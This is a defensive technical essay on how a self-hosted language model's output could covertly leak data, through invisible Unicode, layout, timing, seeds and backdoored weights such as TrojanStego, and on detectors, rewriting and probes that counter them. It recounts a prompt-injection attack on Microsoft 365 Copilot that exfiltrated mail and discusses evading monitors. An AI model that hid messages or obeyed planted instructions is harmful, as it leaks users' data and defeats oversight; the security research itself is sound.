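The wording of a letter is not the only part of it that can carry data. The text may contain characters that don't display. It has a layout and a length, it takes time to arrive, and the software that produced it probably used random numbers. Each of these can leak information, but they need different senders and different observers:

| Carrier | Sender | Who can read it | Evidence |
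|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Altered weights, an injected instruction or altered software | Anyone who receives the electronic text | Demonstrated, once in a commercial product |
| Layout and length | The same three | Anyone who sees the text or, for length, the encrypted traffic | Demonstrated for length, using written instructions |
| Timing, as a side channel | Nobody | Someone who watches the network or shares the server | Demonstrated repeatedly |
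| Timing, as a covert channel | A cooperating program | The same people | Demonstrated between programs, only supposed for weights |
| Random seed | Whoever controls the seed in the inference software | Anyone with the exact text and a copy of the model | Demonstrated for 32 bits |

### Characters that do not display

Computers store text as numbers called code points. Unicode, the worldwide standard for text, assigns each one to a character. Most characters are visible, but some only control how the others are arranged, such as whether two neighbouring letters may join. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found that 130 had no visible effect.

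If one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1, a series of them can encode any message. *STEGOGUARD-LM*, for instance, places eight hidden bits just before the final full stop of an answer. Unicode's Tags block also has an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character. Few fonts display these characters, but several leading models read them as ordinary text, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

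The entropy limit on hidden messages doesn't apply to invisible characters, because they are added to the text rather than encoded in the choice of words. The 5,000-word memo that would take 75 letters at one bit per token could fit into one short letter. But anyone who looked at the file size would notice. A character from the Tags block usually takes four bytes, so the memo's 30,000 characters would add about 120 kilobytes to a letter that is otherwise about two kilobytes.

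In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used the Tags block in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. His account, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, describes a malicious email containing instructions for the assistant. When a user asked Copilot about the email, it followed the instructions, searched the user's other messages without asking, and wrote what it found in invisible characters at the end of a link. If the user clicked the link, the text went to Rehberger's server. His demonstrations extracted sales figures and login codes.

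Microsoft closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only the invisible characters, as low severity in January 2024. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in February, and the attack no longer worked by July. He published his account in August without learning exactly what Microsoft had changed.

Rehberger's attack needed an internet connection and a click, so it would fail on an isolated machine. However, *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026) shows that a fine-tuned model can produce invisible characters too. If the bank's staff emailed a letter written by such a model, the hidden data would leave with it. Printing the letter would remove the invisible characters.

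A simple filter closes this channel. An English business letter needs only letters, digits, punctuation marks and a few symbols, so a program can delete everything else without changing what the customer sees. The filter works even if the bank doesn't know the code or suspect the model. No such filter exists for data hidden in the choice of words, because removing or replacing those words could change the letter's meaning.

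A list of permitted characters is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a character that is invisible in one program may be visible in another. A permitted list also catches letters from other alphabets that look English, such as the Cyrillic "а". Persian and several Indian languages use invisible joining characters in correct spelling, and many emoji contain them too, so a filter for such text has to allow these characters in the right places. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) suggests examining a single suspicious letter with a hex editor, which shows a file's stored bytes instead of the displayed text.

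### Layout and length

Visible formatting can also carry a little data. A letter of 20 sentences, with either one or two spaces after each, holds at most 20 bits. If the reader doesn't care about the order of a list, its n items can appear in n! orders, which gives log₂(n!) bits, or 6.9 bits for five items and 21.8 for ten. By comparison, the secrets in TrojanStego were 32 bits long.

Bits hidden in layout don't raise the limit set by entropy, because a model writes spaces, commas and line breaks as tokens or parts of tokens, and the entropy per token already includes those choices. List order may survive editing better than wording does, since an employee who rephrases an item will often leave it where it is. Spacing is less likely to survive, because many programs tidy it automatically. The bank can remove most of this channel with a fixed template and alphabetical lists.

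Length is harder to standardise, and an eavesdropper can estimate it without reading the text. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses length to send information through encrypted traffic. It alters a skill, which is a file of instructions that people download to help an agent with a certain kind of task. The altered skill makes the agent answer briefly if a chosen subject comes up and at length if it doesn't. Someone watching the network can learn roughly one bit per exchange from the amount of data sent, so four exchanges can distinguish at most 16 subjects.

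Li and colleagues tested skills from 14 fields and report a decoding success rate of 98.8% and a false-positive rate of 8%. These figures measure how well an eavesdropper can tell that somebody is using the altered skill, not how often the eavesdropper identifies the subject. The false-positive rate is also high for real surveillance. If one session in a hundred used the skill, the eavesdropper would get about eight false alarms for every correct one.

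Li and colleagues write that their attack does not work on a model that runs offline, because there is no traffic to observe. That is true of a model on one laptop, but if the bank's staff reach the model over an internal network, a colleague or network administrator might be able to record the traffic. The attacker would also have to get the skill installed.

### Watching encrypted answers arrive

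Chat programs usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. The server sends each token, or a few tokens together, in an encrypted packet. Encryption hides what a packet contains but adds a nearly constant amount to its size, so an eavesdropper can see roughly how long each piece of text is and when it arrived. This side channel works even on models that nobody has tampered with.

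In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used only the timing of a model's output to identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision on open-source systems. This works because some methods of speeding up a model produce predictable tokens faster than surprising ones, so the timing of an answer depends on its content.

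In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or combined timing with packet sizes. They generated 100 ways to ask about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They put each phrasing to 28 hosted models 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic and tested them on 20 phrasings excluded from training.

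Guessing scores about 50% on their scale, and perfect classification scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. Timing was slightly more useful than size for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time. The best score for that model was 83.5%.

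The topic would be much rarer in real traffic than in this test. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could still find 5% to 20% of these conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. They advise caution about this projection, which is justified because the test included only 11,716 unrelated questions. A classifier that made no mistakes on them could still have a true false-positive rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, if it found 20% of the money-laundering conversations, it would raise about 13 false alarms for each one it found.

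They also tested three defences on GPT-4o mini. Adding random characters to each packet, sending five tokens at a time and inserting dummy packets each lowered the attack's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. On most of the other models they tested, though, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed answers.

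A month earlier, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had gone further in *NETECHO* and tried to reconstruct whole conversations. Their attacker first uses the application the victim uses, as an ordinary customer, and records thousands of conversations and their traffic. Language models then reconstruct the victim's text using the recorded conversations whose traffic best matches the victim's.

They report recovering about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. This figure measures how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, not the share of words they got right, and the test conversations followed fixed patterns. In the medical set, the best-matching recorded questions already scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the victim's question, where 1 means identical, and reconstruction raised this to 0.96 at best.

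The most relevant tests for an organisation that hosts its own model are two in which Zhang and colleagues ran the open-weight Qwen3-32B in vLLM. They measured how closely the reconstructed answers matched the real ones character by character. For legal texts in a chat window, similarity rose from 0.42 for the best-matching recorded answers to 0.94 after reconstruction. For medical texts sent directly from vLLM to a program, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.33. The danger evidently depends on the kind of text and the software around the model. Even in the medical test, a classifier identified the correct topic from ten options 87% of the time.

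Zhang and colleagues mention a curious co-worker as a possible attacker. A co-worker at the bank could easily collect sample conversations, and isolating the network from the internet would not keep them out, but they would still need a way to record other people's traffic. The simplest defence is to send each answer in one piece when it is finished, so that an eavesdropper can see only its total size and how long it took. Staff would then wait longer for the first words. Padding the answer between the model and the web server isn't enough if the server then sends it to the browser token by token, as Zhang and colleagues found that many self-hosted chat windows do.

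### Colleagues on the same server

Someone who can't record network traffic may still learn about another user's prompt from how quickly the model answers their own. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same tokens, so the answer starts sooner. If the bank's staff all use the same form, followed by a customer's name, a colleague could try different names and see which one gets a faster reply.

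*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested three published attacks of this kind on three models. One attack had to find the first token of a hidden entry among 467 candidates. It succeeded in 92.4% of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters but in only 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion, where stored results save much less time. Another attack had to recover both a person's name and a medical condition. It succeeded in 59.4% of cases on the larger model and in none on the smaller one.

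The proposed defence, Mirage, counts how many different continuations users try after the same sensitive beginning. It lets one through at normal speed, but if more follow in quick succession, it delays every answer to the speed expected when the server has nothing stored. With Mirage, none of the attacks succeeded more than 0.4% of the time. A first request for a sensitive text still got its first token after about 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418.

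Keeping a separate store for each user also stopped the attacks almost completely, but it increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on the largest model. A bank with a few dozen users might still prefer separate stores, because they are simpler and don't depend on deciding which texts are sensitive.

Delaying answers may not stop an attacker who times other requests waiting in the queue. When stored results save the server work, those requests start sooner. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) found that they started between 10 and 312 milliseconds earlier on average on an otherwise idle vLLM server. An attacker can send several such requests and average their times to reduce the effect of random delays. Mirage lets the server keep the time it saves, so it might be vulnerable to the same attack.

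Mirage also doesn't address leaks through hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported one in November. Companies often give each user of a large server a separate GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, but the GPUs may still share the part of the server that controls access to its main memory. If one GPU writes a lot of data to that memory, another waits slightly longer for its own data. A program on the second GPU can measure the delay without special permissions.

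Song and colleagues first used this as a covert channel. A program on one GPU wrote to memory to signal a 1 and paused to signal a 0, much like the two programs in Lampson's example. At 20 bits per second, 512 bits arrived without an error, although repeat tests had error rates of 1% to 2%. An eight-digit account number stored as text would take about three seconds to send, and a 256-bit encryption key about 13. The data only reach another program on the same server, so someone still has to get them off that server.

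The same measurements also work as a side channel. Song and colleagues estimated the length of another user's answers from how long the memory stayed busy. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths when they controlled the lengths and could separate the requests, but only 0.71 to 0.80 when the model stopped by itself. The whole procedure worked in only six of nine new runs. With some models, they could also detect refusals, because these were shorter than answers. This failed with Mistral-7B, which answered at full length even when a request broke the rules.

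The leak affected models that kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. A small organisation may well run a model this way if the model is too big for its GPU. But the leak did not appear in four tests of vLLM with an add-on that moves stored prompt calculations to main memory in short bursts. Putting users on GPUs with separate memory controllers almost eliminated the leak. This channel poses little risk to the bank if it trusts every program on its server, but more if it rents one GPU in a machine shared with strangers.

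### Could altered weights control the timing?

A tampered model could in theory send a message by varying how long it takes to answer. Rinberg and colleagues list deliberate delays among the ways an attacker inside a data centre could send information out, but did not test this. No published study appears to have shown that a model's weights can be made to control response times for this purpose.

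A model's weights have little direct control over the timing of its output, because the software and hardware determine how long each calculation takes. In experiments by Li and colleagues, when a skill told the model to wait before answering, the model wrote extra tokens instead of pausing cleanly. The skill produced exact pauses only by having the agent run a command on the user's computer.

Altered weights might still affect timing by making the model write more, which takes longer. Timing would then carry no more information than length does, and other users' requests would add noise to it. If the bank sends a letter the next morning, the recipient can see its length but not how long the model took to write it.

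### The random seed

Inference software picks tokens using random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so if the model, prompt and settings also stay the same, the software will normally write the same text.

*Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a receiver with a copy of the model can work out the seed from the finished text. The tests used llama.cpp with 32-bit seeds, so a sender who chooses the seed can hide 32 bits in a text without changing the weights or the way the software picks tokens.

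If the sender encrypts the message before using it as the seed, the method is perfectly secure by the standard of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. An inspector with the same model could also find the seed, but an encrypted message looks like any other seed.

Mächtle and colleagues tested six models on five kinds of text. When the receiver knew the prompt, they recovered the seed for 84.5% of 750 texts, each up to 500 tokens long:

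| Kind of text | Seeds recovered |
|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% |
| News in German | 96.0% |
| Stories | 92.7% |
| Answers to medical questions | 80.0% |
| Program code | 56.7% |

Code did worst because many of its symbols and keywords are almost certain to be chosen whatever the random draw. The highest reported figure, 100% within 300 tokens, applies only to the best combinations of model and type of text. Each combination had only 25 texts, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 89%.

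An outsider would not know the bank's prompt, which contains the customer's file. Mächtle and colleagues found that recovery was still possible without the prompt but needed more text. Most combinations reached 100% with 600 to 800 tokens, although two models never succeeded with code. These results come from the most favourable settings they had tried, including a temperature of 1.1. A 300-word letter, at about 400 tokens, would often be too short. The researchers did not test edited text.

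Whoever sends the message must control the seed. Altered weights can't set it, because the software chooses the seed before the model writes its first token. The risk therefore comes from tampered inference software or from an employee who can change its settings. The employee wouldn't need to tamper with anything, since llama.cpp lets users set the seed. Tampered software would have to find the account number in the customer's file before encoding it in a seed.

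Software that controls the seed could usually choose the tokens as well, and so hide far more than 32 bits. An attacker might still prefer to use the seed because doing so leaves the word frequencies unchanged. Inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal this attack, and a clean copy of the software would stop it only if staff couldn't set the seed themselves. Lowering the temperature makes seeds harder to recover. When the prompt was unknown, the receiver recovered 42% to 46% of seeds at a temperature of 0.7, at most 3% at 0.3 and none at 0.1. Lower temperatures also make the text less varied, but that matters little in a bank's letters.

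## Detecting and disrupting hidden messages in the output

Before the bank's letters go out, a program could check them for hidden messages or rewrite them. Checking doesn't change letters that have no hidden message, but it only helps if the program can identify the ones that do. Rewriting can destroy a message nobody has noticed, but it also changes letters that had nothing wrong with them.

### What an inspector can measure

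An inspector who sees only the text can run it through another language model to find out how predictable it is. The usual measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the other model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If those probabilities are 50%, 40% and 20% for a phrase of three tokens, the perplexity is 2.9. If a hidden message forces a stranger third token with a probability of 2%, it rises to 6.3. The misplaced capital in "Thank you for your Letter" would raise the perplexity of the bank's letter, but so would a customer's unusual surname, so one high score proves little.

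With many letters, the inspector can also measure how far their statistics drift from those of a reference collection. For example, the inspector might count how often each word appears, or how often the writer chose a very improbable one. Measuring this drift is a practical way to estimate the relative entropy in Cachin's definition of security.

A classifier trained on texts with and without hidden messages combines many such clues into one score. The inspector chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more hidden messages but also flags more texts that contain none.

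A classifier may do badly on kinds of text or hiding methods that were not in its training examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) covers 148 ways to hide messages in text and 60 ways to detect them. Most of the newer hiding methods can be adapted to large language models, but researchers have not yet adapted most of the detectors. Researchers usually test detectors on film reviews, tweets and news, and the survey lists unrealistic security tests among the field's open problems. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on a bank's letters. A detector can't be expected to work against a provably secure scheme. Yan and Murawaki trained classifiers to detect their own provably secure scheme, and the classifiers scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

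### Why fine-tuned models are hard to judge

A tampered model like TrojanStego is far from perfectly secure, but Westphal and colleagues argue that these measures still fail against it. The inspector looks for drift from the original model, but fine-tuning a model for an honest purpose, such as writing in a bank's house style, also causes drift. If hiding messages causes no more drift than that, the inspector can't tell the two apart.

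Westphal and colleagues measured the perplexity of their tampered models' text under the original models. They also compared the probabilities that the tampered and original models gave to each next token, using 20 prompts and 32 tokens per answer. Perplexity and the difference in probabilities both rose, but the researchers consider the increases typical of heavy fine-tuning.

They cite a 2023 paper on a training method for the typical range, and did not fine-tune a model without tampering to measure how far it drifted. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim but cites the earlier study for it. Both papers use the claim to justify probes of the model's internal state. The argument is plausible, but it needs a comparison between tampered models and untampered ones fine-tuned on similar material.

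Westphal and colleagues also calculate how little a code could shift the model's token probabilities. Suppose the original model gives its most probable next token a probability of 50% and the runner-up 30%. If the code requires the runner-up, the tampered model only has to bring both to about 40%, with the runner-up slightly higher. Software that always picks the most probable token will then write the runner-up. The two sets of probabilities diverge by only about 0.04 bits.

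They apply this figure to a code with 1,024 groups of tokens, which would carry ten bits per token. The figure doesn't apply there, because only one group can contain the runner-up, and nearly all the others would require a token that is very unlikely under the original model. If the remaining 20% of the probability is spread evenly over one token in each of the other 1,022 groups, their formula gives an average divergence of about 1.8 bits per token, more than forty times their figure.

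The calculation is sound for two groups, the number used in the experiments, as long as the second choice is fairly likely. In the same example, the average drift would be about 0.02 bits, but this is the smallest possible value, and training may produce more. Similarly, when the tampered model predicts the original's most likely tokens, its perplexity must be at least 1.41 with two groups, and this minimum approaches 2 as the number of groups grows. Neither result measures how far a real tampered model, or an untampered one, drifts.

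### Which model to compare with

The argument rests on a premise about what the inspector has for comparison. Westphal and colleagues assume that it is the original model, from before any fine-tuning. Whether this is true depends on where the bank's model came from:

| The bank's situation | Available reference | What drift would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader claims to have changed nothing | The developer's original | Something is wrong, though comparing the files is easier |
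| The uploader claims to have improved the model | The developer's original | Very little, because improvement also causes drift |
| The weights are clean but the software may be altered | The same weights in clean software | The software may be choosing tokens by a hidden rule |

The premise fits the second case, which is the one Meier and colleagues describe. The bank could try to get a better reference by fine-tuning the original model on its own past letters. The result would still differ from the uploader's model for innocent reasons, such as different training examples, and a bank that had made its own letter-writing model would have little need for the uploader's.

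In the third case, the inspector can do much better. *STEALTH* (2026) tested detectors on news comments written by several families of models. One set of comments came from a deliberately crude hiding scheme whose rounding errors make very improbable tokens too rare. RoBERTa, the best of four classifiers on this scheme, scored between 0.515 and 0.585, where guessing gives 0.5. An inspector with the sender's exact model detected the scheme in every family by counting the improbable tokens across many comments.

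The bank has the exact model in the second case too, since it runs the tampered copy on its own server, but this doesn't help. Clean software draws tokens according to the tampered model's probabilities, so the letters contain just as many improbable tokens as those probabilities predict. The bank lacks the model it would need for comparison, the one the uploader would have made without the hidden code.

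Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) address a harder version of this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They want to know whether models hide information in their reasoning, the notes that some models write before answering. The problem is harder because collecting innocent notes as a reference would require already knowing which notes are innocent. They propose comparing how much a text helps a reader who knows the code with how much it helps an equally capable reader who doesn't.

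That comparison works without a reference, but it requires seeing what the informed reader does with the text. In the experiments, the model that wrote the notes also read them, so the researchers could test it. The bank can't do this because its informed reader is a thief outside the building, who may not use the account number for months.

### Ten messages in 100,000 letters

Even a fairly good detector has trouble when hidden messages are rare. Suppose the bank sends 100,000 letters, ten of which carry messages, and its detector catches half of those ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

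| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a message | 5 | 5 |
| Innocent letters | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

Only about one flagged letter in 200 carries a message. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of letters that carry a message, c is the share of messages that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. *STEGOGUARD-LM* cites a paper by Stefan Axelsson from 2000 that made the same point about alarms for computer break-ins.

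For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.005%, or one innocent letter in 20,000. To be reasonably sure that a detector is this good, its developer would have to test it on about 60,000 innocent letters and get no false alarms.

False alarms about hidden messages are also harder to resolve than those in other kinds of security work. If a virus scanner flags a file, an analyst can study what the file does. But an employee who rereads a flagged letter will usually find that it looks normal, whether or not it hides a message.

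The bank is more likely to detect hidden messages if it judges the model across many letters instead of judging each letter separately. A model like TrojanStego encodes a secret whenever its prompt contains one, so its messages would not be rare. If a detector flags half of a tampered model's letters and 1% of an untampered model's, it would flag about 50 of every 100 letters from the first and about one from the second. But the detector may mistake an untampered fine-tuned model's style for a sign of hidden messages, and then it would flag many of that model's letters for the same reason. The bank would still need to find a suitable reference. Judging the model also doesn't help with occasional messages, such as those caused by an instruction hidden in one customer's email.

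### Why rewriting destroys messages

Rewriting works even if the bank doesn't know which letters carry messages, because the receiver usually needs the exact tokens in the exact order. Meier and colleagues explain that under TrojanStego's odd-even rule, each replaced token has a one-in-two chance of changing its bit. Inserting or moving text disrupts the rest of the message from that point.

If a rewriter replaced one token in five and left the rest in place, each of the 32 bits would have a 90% chance of staying correct. All 32 would stay correct about 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). A real rewrite also adds and removes words, so the receiver would soon read bits from the wrong positions.

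Meier and colleagues call paraphrasing an effective defence but expect future attackers to use codes that tolerate it, for instance by repeating the secret. They also conclude that attackers can reliably extract secrets even when users modify the outputs, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from their test on later parts of unedited answers, and they did not paraphrase anything.

The key-dependent rule of Westphal and colleagues may be harder to disrupt with small edits. It tends to put similar tokens in the same group, so replacing a word with a similar one may leave the hidden bit unchanged. They did not test rewriting, but they measured how often tokens change when software splits a finished text into tokens again. With Llama's vocabulary and passages from Wikipedia, 7.8% of tokens changed. This changed the group of 7.3% of tokens under the odd-even rule, but only 0.45% under the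 key-dependent rule. A bank should therefore prefer a rewriter that restructures whole sentences to one that swaps individual words.

Making the original model's word choices more random is not a substitute for rewriting its output. When Westphal and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, the rate at which hidden messages were recovered exactly changed by −7.8 to +1.5 percentage points across 16 tampered models. These models assign high probability to all the suitable tokens in the group that encodes the intended bit, so a different random draw usually encodes the same bit.

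### StegoGuard-LM

Martha Dimgba and George Williams published the most direct test of these defences in November 2026. Their system, StegoGuard-LM, sits between the sender and the receiver and can rewrite every output or only those that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams measured whether the receiver could still read the hidden message afterwards.

Dimgba and Williams started with 160 innocent answers from two models of about 7 billion parameters each. The answers covered ten conversational and technical topics and were roughly 64 or 256 tokens long. They then tried to hide a message in each answer in three ways:

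- The rank code generates a new answer and picks each token from the model's eight most likely candidates, according to a secret rule. It carries one bit per token, like TrojanStego.
- The synonym code swaps words in the existing answer. For example, changing "crucial" to "important" encodes a 0. The messages were only one to four bits long.
- The third code adds eight bits in invisible characters.

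The synonym code failed on 52 answers because they contained no suitable word. The main comparison uses the 104 answers in which all three codes worked.

The detector uses 17 measures of each text, most of them based on how predictable the text is to two small language models. For the main comparison, Dimgba and Williams tested it on topics left out of its training. They set a cautious threshold to target a false-positive rate of 1%, and a sensitive one to get the best balance between catching messages and avoiding false alarms. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters and removed them. For everything else, the defence was to have Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, rewrite the text completely.

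| Out of 104 each | Every output treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Innocent outputs altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter destroyed 103 synonym messages when it treated every output, but just one when it treated only the outputs that the cautious detector flagged. A better rewriter would not have helped, because the detector did not flag the other messages.

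Together, the cautious detector and the scanner caught half of all the messages and flagged about 1% of innocent outputs, the same rates as in the example of the 100,000 letters. But they caught all the invisible messages and almost none of the synonym messages. An attacker who knew this would use synonyms, and the bank would catch about one message in a hundred instead of half. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 104 innocent outputs. The true rate could be as high as 5%, which would mean 5,000 false alarms in the example.

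The sensitive detector altered 34% of innocent outputs. With it, the bank would rewrite about 34,000 innocent letters and still miss almost a third of the synonym messages. If the bank could accept that many altered letters, it would do better to rewrite them all.

The detector found rank messages much more easily than synonym messages. Given one text with a rank message and one with no hidden message, it scored the text with the message higher 98.6% of the time, compared with 72.5% for synonym messages. This is partly because the rank code produced badly written text, such as an answer about time management that contains "pro Crastination" and "schedulING". A subtler one-bit-per-token code might be harder to detect, although rewriting every output should still scramble the message.

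Rewriting seems to have thoroughly destroyed the rank messages. The decoder returned only about 7% as many bits as the original messages contained, and 469 of those 946 bits were correct, which is no better than guessing. Dimgba and Williams caution that a better decoder might extract more.

Rewriting at random, so that an attacker can't predict the new wording, had no clear benefit. No rank messages survived in 312 random rewrites, but ten synonym messages did.

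### An attacker who changes codes

Dimgba and Williams also ran a smaller test, with 48 answers and the sensitive detector, in which the attacker learned after each of four rounds whether the receiver had read the whole message. The detector had an advantage because nine of the ten versions it combined had already seen each innocent answer in training. In the last round, an attacker who never changed anything got a total of 10 bits through across the 48 answers. One who switched between the rank and synonym codes after each failure got 19 or 20 through, depending on whether the rewriting was random.

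The difference came from only six or seven answers and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Even 20 bits is less than one TrojanStego secret. Still, it makes sense that switching would help, because every message that got through used synonyms, and an attacker who began with the rank code only had to abandon it. An outsider reading the bank's letters would get similar feedback by noticing which ones decode to something sensible. However, they could not change a code already built into the bank's model without getting the bank to install a new version.

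### How far the results apply

In StegoGuard-LM, the attacker either intercepts an innocent answer and replaces it, or controls the software that picks the tokens. StegoGuard-LM did not test altered weights, but its results for rewriting should carry over to a model like TrojanStego, because TrojanStego's receiver also depends on exact tokens. The results for detection may not carry over, because Dimgba and Williams trained the detector on innocent answers from the same two models that wrote the test answers, and a bank with a tampered model has no innocent answers from it to train on.

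The synonym messages, which matter most, were also very short. Each held at most four bits, so sending an eight-digit account number would take at least seven answers, even with the number stored compactly in 27 bits. For a one-bit message, such as whether a merger will go ahead, an attacker who receives nothing can still guess correctly half the time. The experiment shows little about larger models, which might hide messages more naturally or rewrite text more faithfully.

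All three codes are fragile, but Anwar and colleagues point out that some others survive paraphrasing. In one experiment, models learned to reason about coin tosses using code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answer correct did not make this reasoning much clearer to a model without the code. A paraphraser trained specifically to make the reasoning clear almost eliminated the advantage of knowing the code, but its training required a model that knew it.

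A code based on what a letter says is even harder to remove. If a letter mentions the branch's opening hours to signal 1 and omits them to signal 0, every faithful rewrite preserves the bit. Such codes carry much less than one bit per token, so rewriting still forces the attacker to send smaller secrets or collect more letters. Rewriting therefore protects a password better than news of a merger, which takes fewer bits to send.

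### What rewriting costs

A rewrite can change what a text means. In one example from StegoGuard-LM, the original answer advised students to balance academic work and personal life. The rewrite dropped this advice and told them to take breaks, which the original had not mentioned. That does no harm in a text about time management, but a sentence added to a bank's letter could be a promise the bank has to keep.

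Dimgba and Williams measured changes in meaning with a similarity score, where 1 means identical. In the smaller test, innocent answers averaged 0.987, but two-thirds of them had not been rewritten. The rewritten ones averaged 0.96, and the lowest score was about 0.90. The same model did the rewriting and the scoring, and no people judged the results. A similarity score can also miss a serious mistake, since a letter with the wrong repayment date is still very similar to the original.

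A bank can reduce this risk by having software check that every name, date and amount is the same in the draft and the rewritten letter. Staff would still have to read the rewritten letter, even if they had approved the draft, because rewriting could introduce errors. They also have to send the rewritten letter as it stands, because the original draft would still contain any hidden message.

Some texts can't be rewritten freely. In a contract, replacing "must" with "should" can remove an obligation. Changing a single name in program code may stop it working or change what it does. Automatic formatting tools can standardise the layout of code without changing what it does, but they leave most names and methods unchanged. For standard contracts and notices, the bank could use approved wording and let the model fill in only a few fields, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

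Filters have fewer side effects than rewriting because they make only specific changes. In StegoGuard-LM, the filter for invisible characters left every rank-based and synonym-based message intact. A spelling checker that corrects odd capitals would flip some of TrojanStego's bits, but it couldn't alter bits encoded in a choice between two correct words. Filters can therefore supplement rewriting but not replace it.

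The bank also has to trust the rewriting model, which may also be downloaded from the internet. If the same attacker has tampered with both models, the rewriter could put a hidden message into the new version. The bank can make this less likely by getting the two models from unrelated sources. It should also give the rewriter only the draft, not the customer's file. A tampered rewriter that shares no secret code with the first model could then leak only information visible in the draft.

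## Inspecting the model and replaying its computation

An organisation that runs its own model can check more than the finished text. It holds the weights, it can record the numbers that the model computes while writing, and it can run the same computation again. Which of these checks helps depends on what is hiding the data:

| Sender | Probing internal activity | Further fine-tuning | Checking signatures | Replaying answers |
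|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Worked in laboratory tests on one kind of secret | Erased TrojanStego's code | Works if the alteration came after the publisher signed the file | Fails without a trusted copy of the weights |
| Altered inference software | Fails | Fails | Works if the software has a signature too | Works, unless the data are in the seed |
| Injected instructions | Not tested | Not tested | Fails | Fails, because the rerun includes the instructions |
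| An unaltered model acting on its own | Not tested | Not tested | Fails | Fails |

### Reading the secret inside the model

A language model consists of a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple predictor that tries to read one fact from these numbers. It computes

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

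where the h's are activations and the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples with known answers. If the fact is whether a hidden bit is 1, a positive y can mean yes and a negative y no. A predictor this simple can't work out much by itself. If it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in an accessible form.

An untampered model also processes any account number in its prompt, so finding the number in the activations doesn't prove tampering. The relevant evidence is how easily the number can be read from the activations, and where. When a model is writing about opening hours, an account number should have little effect on its choice of the next word, unless the model has been tampered with to encode the number in that choice. Westphal and colleagues therefore compared their tampered models with the untampered originals at four depths, using 1,000 prompts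 that contained different invented secrets and were written in a style unlike the training prompts.

The first of the two kinds of probe tested is for a defender who has already worked out the code. It consists of 32 predictors, one for each hidden bit. With most of the codes, the predictors were right 95% to 100% of the time at the final layer of the tampered models, compared with about 60% for the originals. In the middle layers, the tampered models mostly looked like the originals.

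The second kind is more useful to a bank, since a bank that knew the code could simply decode its own letters. It ignores the code and predicts a list of numbers that represents the secret itself. The researchers measured how close the prediction u came to the true list v by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. In one version of Llama, tampering raised it from 0.18 to 0.51.

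In their abstract, Westphal and colleagues report that probes detect the secret with "up to 33% higher accuracy" in tampered models, but they don't say which probe they mean. The figure is closer to the rise of 0.33 in that version of Llama than to the results for single bits, where the gap was 35 to 40 percentage points. Either way, it doesn't mean that a defender could read a third more passwords.

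The researchers also tested whether probes need a message that somebody can read. They trained models to scramble the secret before encoding it, so that even the attacker couldn't recover it from the text. The second kind of probe still found the secret more easily in these models than in the original ones, except in the fully fine-tuned Ministral. Predicting single bits worked in only three of eight cases. This supports the idea that the trace comes from how the model handles the secret and doesn't depend on a particular code, which would mean an attacker can't remove it just by inventing a new code.

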